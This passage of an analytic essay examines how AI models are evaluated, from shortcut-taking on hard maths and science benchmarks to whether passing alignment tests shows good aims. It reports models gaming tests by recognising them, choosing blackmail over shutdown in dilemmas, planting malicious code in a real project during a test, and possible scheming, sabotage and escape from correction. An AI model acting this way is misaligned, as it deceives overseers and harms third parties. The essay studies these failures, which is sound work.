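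Experts with PhDs in the relevant subjects labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution. Of the 293 solutions in the final comparison, the experts labelled 103 as shortcuts and 190 as clean. The panel missed 40 of the shortcuts (39%) and flagged 32 of the clean solutions (17%).

Ren and colleagues treat all their shortcut rates as lower bounds because the shortcuts the panel missed outnumbered the solutions it wrongly flagged. This reasoning is only safe where shortcuts are common. Shortcuts made up about 35% of their sample because they had deliberately filled it with solutions that an earlier detector had flagged. In a batch of 1,000 solutions with only 100 shortcuts, a panel with the same error rates would find 61 of the shortcuts and wrongly flag about 150 other solutions, making shortcuts look about twice as common as they were.

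The panel probably produces fewer false positives on ordinary solutions, since it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. Ren and colleagues also used the expert labels to correct the earlier detector's rates for the sampling. The estimates for three strong models rose in every subject, including from 31% to about 37% in mathematics. The average rates on hard problems may well be too low, but a low rate for a particular model could be an overestimate.

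### Shortcuts on hard problems

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Part of this rise occurs because the two harder groups included weak models and the textbook group didn't. With only the strongest current model from each family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

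These percentages also include shortcuts that led to wrong answers, although the definition requires a right one. To see how much unearned credit a model received, we need the share of its correct answers that came from shortcuts. Across the 11 models, this ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%. Ren and colleagues use it to calculate what they call derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all problems that a model solves correctly without a shortcut:

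derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers reached by a shortcut)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this is 48.1% × (1 − 0.21) = 38.0%. The table shows the five most accurate models and the least accurate one, on the competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam together.

| | Accuracy | Correct answers reached by a shortcut | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
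| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but after the adjustment for shortcuts, Kimi-K3 leads and Gemini rises from fifth place to second. Gemini's rise is partly suspect because Gemini was on the panel. Its solutions needed two votes out of two to count as shortcuts, while GPT-5.5's needed two out of three. The comparison between Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.5 is fairer because they faced the same panel. But their adjusted scores differ by only 3.7 points, or about 12 problems, and the panel disagreed with the experts on a quarter of solutions. The results are better evidence that the ranking depends on the standard used than that Kimi-K3 reasons best.

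Weaker models took shortcuts more often when they couldn't solve a problem, but their shortcuts seldom worked. Only 7% of GPT-4.1's shortcuts led to a right answer. For Claude Opus 4.7, the published figures imply that shortcuts were right about 43% of the time and other solutions about 42%. Claude probably used shortcuts on different kinds of problems, since answers like whole numbers are easier to search for than formulas. Even so, someone who judged Claude's methods only by how often they gave right answers would have no reason here to prefer derivations to shortcuts.

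### Six consecutive primes

In Ren and colleagues' main example of a shortcut, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It calculated the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 to see which were prime. It then multiplied groups of those primes until one group gave the right product.

Ren and colleagues say that this solution meets all three of their conditions for a shortcut, partly because it shows only that the six primes multiply to the given number. But that is a complete proof of the answer, because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order (the theorem of unique factorisation). The check on thallium sulphate was weaker because it left other salts open.

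The proof depends on the model having actually tested the numbers. In another solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The panel's predecessor accepted the claim, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. If the primality tests in the six-primes solution were genuine, that solution is not a shortcut under the definition, which requires that a shortcut leave the answer unestablished.

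The solution can count as a shortcut only because the model used a search where the examiners wanted number theory. This objection differs from the one against the thallium solution. Goldman and BonJour disagreed about what justifies a belief, but both could accept that the model was justified in its answer about the primes. The procedure-based standard in this study instead tests whether the model used a particular skill, and it relies on the examiners' view of what that skill is. Someone else might think the clever part was noticing that the primes must lie near the sixth root.

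Derivation-adjusted accuracy deducts credit both for unsupported answers and for well-supported answers reached in an unwelcome way, without showing how much was lost to each. A mathematician who wanted to rely on the answers would care only about the unsupported ones, while a teacher might care about both.

### Forbidding shortcuts

If models can derive the answers they reach by shortcuts, telling them not to take shortcuts should produce more derivations. Ren and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 1,008 answers to hard problems for each set of instructions. Every new set let the model answer that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. One listed forbidden strategies, and another required a proof that no other answer was possible. A third explained the grading but allowed a full search where that was the intended method. The strictest required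 the model to name its method before starting, then label each key step as derived or guessed.

| Instructions | Accuracy | All solutions using a shortcut | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| List of forbidden strategies | 38.3% | 10.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove the answer is the only one | 37.6% | 9.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
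| Explain the grading | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Name the method first | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Shortcuts became much rarer, but derivation-adjusted accuracy hardly rose under any of the instructions. Ren and colleagues conclude that on the hardest problems the models had little hidden ability for the instructions to bring out. On competition math problems, which the models could more often solve honestly, demanding a proof raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%.

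The flat averages are reasonable evidence that the models couldn't easily have derived most of those answers. They are weaker evidence about competence, because a model may have a good derivation but decline to answer because it doubts that the derivation is rigorous enough. The strictest instructions seem to have had this effect, since they lowered derivation-adjusted accuracy by 3.4 points overall and 5.8 points in physics. Ren and colleagues also based the instructions and the panel on the same expert labels, so some models may have learned from the instructions how to make a guess look like a derivation to the panel.

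### From answers to proofs

Examiners can make shortcuts less useful by asking for a proof instead of a number. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade language models' full solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5%. Reasoning models were already doing well in competitions that asked only for a number, so their scores there had greatly overstated their ability to write proofs.

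That gap has since closed at this level. AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores for their systems at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Graders mark written proofs, so a lucky final answer would earn few points. The 2025 results still show the risk of inferring one ability from another, but they are not evidence of what current systems can do.

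A grader who marks a proof judges more than the final answer, but not how the model found the proof. The model might have seen the key idea at once or written a thousand failed attempts first. Anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore how the proof was found.

### When the result is enough

A computer can also check a proof if it is written in a formal language. A small program verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. People can accept the theorem without trusting those agents or reading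 their reasoning, as long as they make sure that the formal statement means what they think it does and that the checker works.

Checking the proof can't settle who deserves credit for it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is valid either way, but resolving the dispute would require finding out how OpenAI's system arrived at it.

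Customers often care mainly about what they receive. A client who ordered an animation has little reason to object if an AI agent made it in an unusual way. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real freelance projects and measured how often people judged an agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

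This test is only as good as the judges' ability to spot defects in the work. A client can watch a whole animation without noticing that an agent copied part of it from another artist, or accept a website with a security flaw that nobody exploits until the following year. When defects can stay hidden, the client has a practical reason to ask how the agent did the work.

### From one success to a skill

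The evidence testers need depends on what they want to claim about a model. To claim that it did a task, they need to check the result and check that the model didn't get it from someone else. If a question might contain a leaked answer, they can replace that answer with a wrong one and see whether the model gives the wrong one, as Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) did in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*.

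To claim that the model can repeat its success, evaluators need a record of success on new tasks of the same kind. The lower the chance of guessing correctly, the shorter that record can be. The method doesn't matter for this claim unless the new tasks differ in ways that would make it fail. The model that found the six primes could probably find another six consecutive primes by searching near the sixth root of their product.

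Saying that a model has a skill implies that it can also do tasks that look different from those in the test, so the claim needs evidence about the model's method. The model's written reasoning may provide some, if it reflects how the model reached the answer. Testers can also choose problems on which the skill and a shortcut would give different results, such as 13 × 12 for a system that may have memorised the table up to 12 × 12, or, in a test of factoring, a product of primes that aren't close together.

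Jones played brilliant moves against two grandmasters by relaying each one's moves to the other, and he could do it again whenever two grandmasters agreed to play him at once. A game against only one of them would show whether he can play chess himself.

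## Whether passing tests vindicates an alignment method

Developers test how AI models behave as well as what they can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), treats a model as aligned if it reliably acts as intended and stays within the limits people have set for it. When models pass tests of this, their developers have an obvious argument for the training method. Call the method M:

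1. Models trained by M behaved well in tests.
2. The tests resemble the situations in which people will use the models.
3. So the models will behave well in use.
4. So M works, in the sense that it gives models good aims.

The first premise holds only if the graders notice bad behaviour when it happens. The second requires the tests to match real use in everything that affects the model's behaviour, including whether the model thinks it is being checked. That is hard to arrange because the model is always being checked in a test.

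The last step has a different problem, which is that we should expect good conduct in tests both from a model with good aims and from one that wants to pass. In the same way, an honest cashier and a dishonest one who knows where the cameras are will both leave the money in the till. If both models would pass equally often, we can't tell them apart however many tests they pass. Passing does count against a third possibility, that the model has bad aims and doesn't hide them. A model needn't be cunning to want to pass, because training reinforces whatever scores well and could give it a habit of behaving well in situations that look like tests.

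Someone who cares only about conduct could stop at step 3 if tests covered every situation, just as a shop that films every till all day can safely employ the dishonest cashier. But tests cover a tiny share of the situations a model will meet, so people need some idea of its aims to predict what it will do in the others.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could be, statisticians usually look for the value that makes a clean run only 5% likely:

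(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean tests, the bound is about 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all. The last column below shows the most failures a day consistent with the bound if people used the model a million times a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses |
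|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Statisticians call this a bound with 95% confidence. It means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, a run this long without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

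The tests also have to be independent. A tester might reach 300 by running ten scenarios 30 times each. If each scenario either always or never brings out the failure, the tester really has ten trials, and the bound is about 26%. (The 3/n formula is a little too high for such small numbers.)

Developers can also get a perfect test record by training more versions of a model. If they train 20 versions and each fails 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes all 300 tests. They then need to test that version on new scenarios, as with the forecaster picked out of 1,024.

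None of these bounds applies if the model behaves differently in use than in testing. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Only about 30 of the 300 clean tests show how it acts when it thinks nobody is checking, so the bound for those situations is about 10%. If it recognises every test, the clean run puts no limit on how often it misbehaves elsewhere, and 3,000 more tests of the same kind won't help.

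### A perfect score that meant little

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised the tests. Researchers at Anthropic then suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Neel Nanda, who works on the internal mechanisms of models at Google DeepMind, also describes the case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

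The 8% is good evidence that the original zero depended on Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. It isn't necessarily how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, since interfering with a model's internals might itself cause some misbehaviour.

Sonnet 4.5 had another advantage because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios much like those in one of the tests. Anthropic later reported how well this kind of training works compared with other approaches.

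### Training on reasons

The test puts a model in a fictional dilemma. For example, a company is about to shut the model down, and the model discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair. It can blackmail him or accept the shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop Claude from choosing options like blackmail. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training took place before the test was published and so could not have included descriptions of it.

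The researchers tried the most direct approach first. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well, and trained on those. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as one asking the model to be transparent and to leave important decisions to people, and deleted the instruction before training. The model behaved no better in these examples, since it had also refused to misbehave in the first set. But it now tended to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of leaving the temptation unmentioned. After training on the best set of these responses, the model misbehaved about 3% of the time.

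The last set of examples was quite different from the test, because a user faced the dilemma and asked Claude for advice. The user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gave a careful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The table shows average misbehaviour in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

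| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also behaved best overall on a broader automated assessment, while training on dilemmas like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on audits that the training hadn't targeted. Sonnet 4.5 had the same weakness. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train directly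 on dilemmas like those in a test, because this can remove the behaviour that testers look for without fixing the underlying problem.

The deleted instructions may explain some of the improvement from 15% to 3%. In the experiment with perfect labels, deleting an instruction that encouraged cheating made a model cheat more, even though its examples were honest. Deleting an instruction that encourages good behaviour might help for the same reason, whatever the examples say about ethics. But this explanation doesn't work well for the advice. Claude drafted the advice under such an instruction, then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%, so the content of the final answers mattered a lot.

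"Reasons" here means the explanation Claude gives the user. Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the longer reasoning Claude can do before answering, so they didn't train its reasoning traces. They also judged the training by its results, and recommend teaching a model why an act is wrong because models taught this way misbehaved less often. Lightman and colleagues gave the same kind of defence for grading steps.

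Training a model on documents also lowered its blackmail rate, from 65% to 19% in a study by Kutasov and colleagues. The documents were texts about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, though the stories weren't about blackmail. But the model gave different answers when asked what it believes and what Claude believes, which suggests it had learned about some of Claude's values without adopting them. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same difference.

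Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training data generalizes better than other data, in short dilemmas and on older models. They also warned that their techniques might become less effective as models become more capable.

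### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

Answering questions may be one of the narrow contexts. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model's conduct matched its own judgement of what it was doing.

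Models on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary and carry on from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. From each edited summary, they did two things:

- They let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet so that nobody could be harmed.
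- They asked the model directly about the maintainer and whether an attack would be within the rules.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would do real harm.

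The size of the gap depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. The questions and the attacks also came from separate runs, so a model didn't usually condemn the attack and then carry it out a moment later. It may have overlooked the harm while focused on the task, which is hardly better for anyone relying on it.

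The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. Its reasoning more often mentioned that this might be an alignment test, and models generally don't attack when their reasoning mentions this, so better training may not be why it didn't.

If an interviewer had asked Mythos 5 about the attack, its answer would have been reassuring. Asking for a model's opinion therefore can't replace testing its conduct, at least on long and difficult tasks. Teaching Sonnet 4 to give good advice did improve its conduct in short dilemmas. Mythos 5 probably had training of this kind too, since Anthropic says it has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet it could give a good answer and still do the wrong thing. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long tasks. They couldn't test this because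 they didn't know the details of the training.

### When failures can no longer be corrected

People can read cases like these as reasons for confidence or for alarm. In each, a test or an incident exposed a problem, and researchers learned something about how to fix it. Before Claude 4, for example, nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training consisted of conversations. This was good enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for models that act on their own using tools. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

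Nanda and colleagues think this kind of feedback is the best guide to progress. Their team at Google DeepMind now measures its progress on "proxy tasks", which are problems in today's models that stand in for problems expected in later ones. For example, they can't study awareness of being tested in highly capable future models, but they could study it in Sonnet 4.5. They regard this as one of the best available ways to predict which remedies will work later.

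Other people think the decisive cases will be different in kind. A very capable system with bad aims might be able to prevent people from correcting it, so they might not get a second chance after its first serious failure. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* calls catastrophic misalignment a problem "we won't get to see and iterate on" in the way scientists usually do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Someone can therefore accept the whole record of success and still reject the conclusion that the same methods will work on future models.

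To see why, compare two hypotheses about a method:

- It works on AI systems of every level of ability.
- It works until systems are able to escape correction, and then fails.

Both hypotheses predict the same results so far, so the record can't favour one over the other. Anyone who cites it as evidence for the first hypothesis assumes that the method will work the same way in untested cases as in tested ones. Someone who doubts the method has no reason to grant this, so the argument begs the question.

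But a hypothesis has to do more than fit past results to be worth worrying about. The second hypothesis also needs a reason why it matters whether people can still correct the system, and there are some good ones. A system that could get away with misbehaving would have less reason to pretend, and people find it harder to judge work they couldn't do themselves. These reasons also suggest experiments on current models, such as checking how a model acts when it has no idea that anyone is watching, or whether people can catch errors in work they couldn't do. Such experiments can make the second hypothesis less likely, but some of the difference between a system people can correct and one they can't will always remain untested.

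The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, answers two arguments that experiments can't be enough. One is that a superintelligent system could take over as soon as it existed, leaving no time to experiment on it. Carlsmith thinks containing such a system would at least be much easier if people only examined its internals and didn't try to use it. The other argument is that building a superintelligent system safely requires extremely deep understanding, as rocket engineering does. Carlsmith agrees, but points out that engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly from theories they could test. One weakness of this comparison is that engineers could build another rocket after one exploded, whereas people who doubt alignment tests worry about a failure that leaves nobody able to try again.

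Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligence is still an unsolved problem, that a tendency to blackmail isn't yet catastrophic at models' current level of ability, and that it remains to be seen whether their methods will keep working. Their results are good evidence for the narrower claim that the methods make current models behave better.

### Checking alignment research done by AI

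If AI systems improve quickly, human researchers may not have time to solve these problems on their own. Carlsmith thinks people should therefore try very hard to have AI do alignment research at the level of the best human experts. People would then have to decide whether to trust the research, and they could examine either the research itself or the AI that produced it.

Suppose you want to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate. You could check what the book says, or you could find out who wrote it and how. Carlsmith calls the first output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation. Most judgements combine them. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper checks the argument, but also assumes that the colleague was trying to get it right. We would need separate evidence to assume the same of an AI system.

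How well people can evaluate the output depends on the kind of research. Evaluation is easiest when people agree on a number to improve, such as how often a model flatters users. In ordinary experimental science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but they can test an interpretation by checking its further predictions. Mathematical work is fairly easy to check too. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, such as identifying new dangers or planning an overall strategy, where people can only think and argue about the answer. Experts have often disagreed about such questions for a very long time.

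Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude worked on 10 categories of alignment failure, including privacy violations, by searching the literature, proposing methods and training models. In every category, Claude found a fix that improved scores on public tests without making the model less capable. Anthropic also calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Better scores aren't enough, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training close to a test improved the score without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere. Checking a fix properly requires tests on which the AI researcher wasn't trying to improve the score.

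AI can help people with output-focused evaluation, for example by splitting a long argument into small parts or debating its weak points. This help has limits, and Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could judge a new string theory paper, however cleverly the task was divided. But people only need to evaluate research at the level of top human experts, which is much easier than evaluating research far beyond that level.

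When people can't judge the output well enough, they have to rely more on process-focused evaluation. Carlsmith describes this as working out how an AI will generalise from subjects where people can check its work to subjects where they can't. Researchers can study its behaviour across many subjects or examine its internals. They could also train it to imitate a trusted researcher and investigate whether it still does what that researcher would do when nobody can check the answer.

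All of this is harder if the AI is scheming, or secretly seeking power. A schemer might sabotage its research or deliberately do it badly. It could also make the process-focused evidence misleading by working honestly wherever people can check and cheating elsewhere. People would then have to rely more on output-focused evaluation. Carlsmith would prefer to avoid using schemers, either by using systems without long-term goals or by detecting and preventing scheming. If people had to use systems that might be scheming, Carlsmith would use them only for work that people can check very thoroughly, and only until people find a way to rule out scheming in their successors.

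Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. This could go wrong in the same way as Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge if people relied on an AI's work to decide whether to trust that AI. The experiments help because people can check them independently. For example, researchers can test a new way of catching sabotage by training some models to sabotage their work and seeing whether the method catches them. The researchers already know which models are saboteurs, so they can tell whether the method is right, although a real schemer might hide in ways that the trained saboteurs don't.
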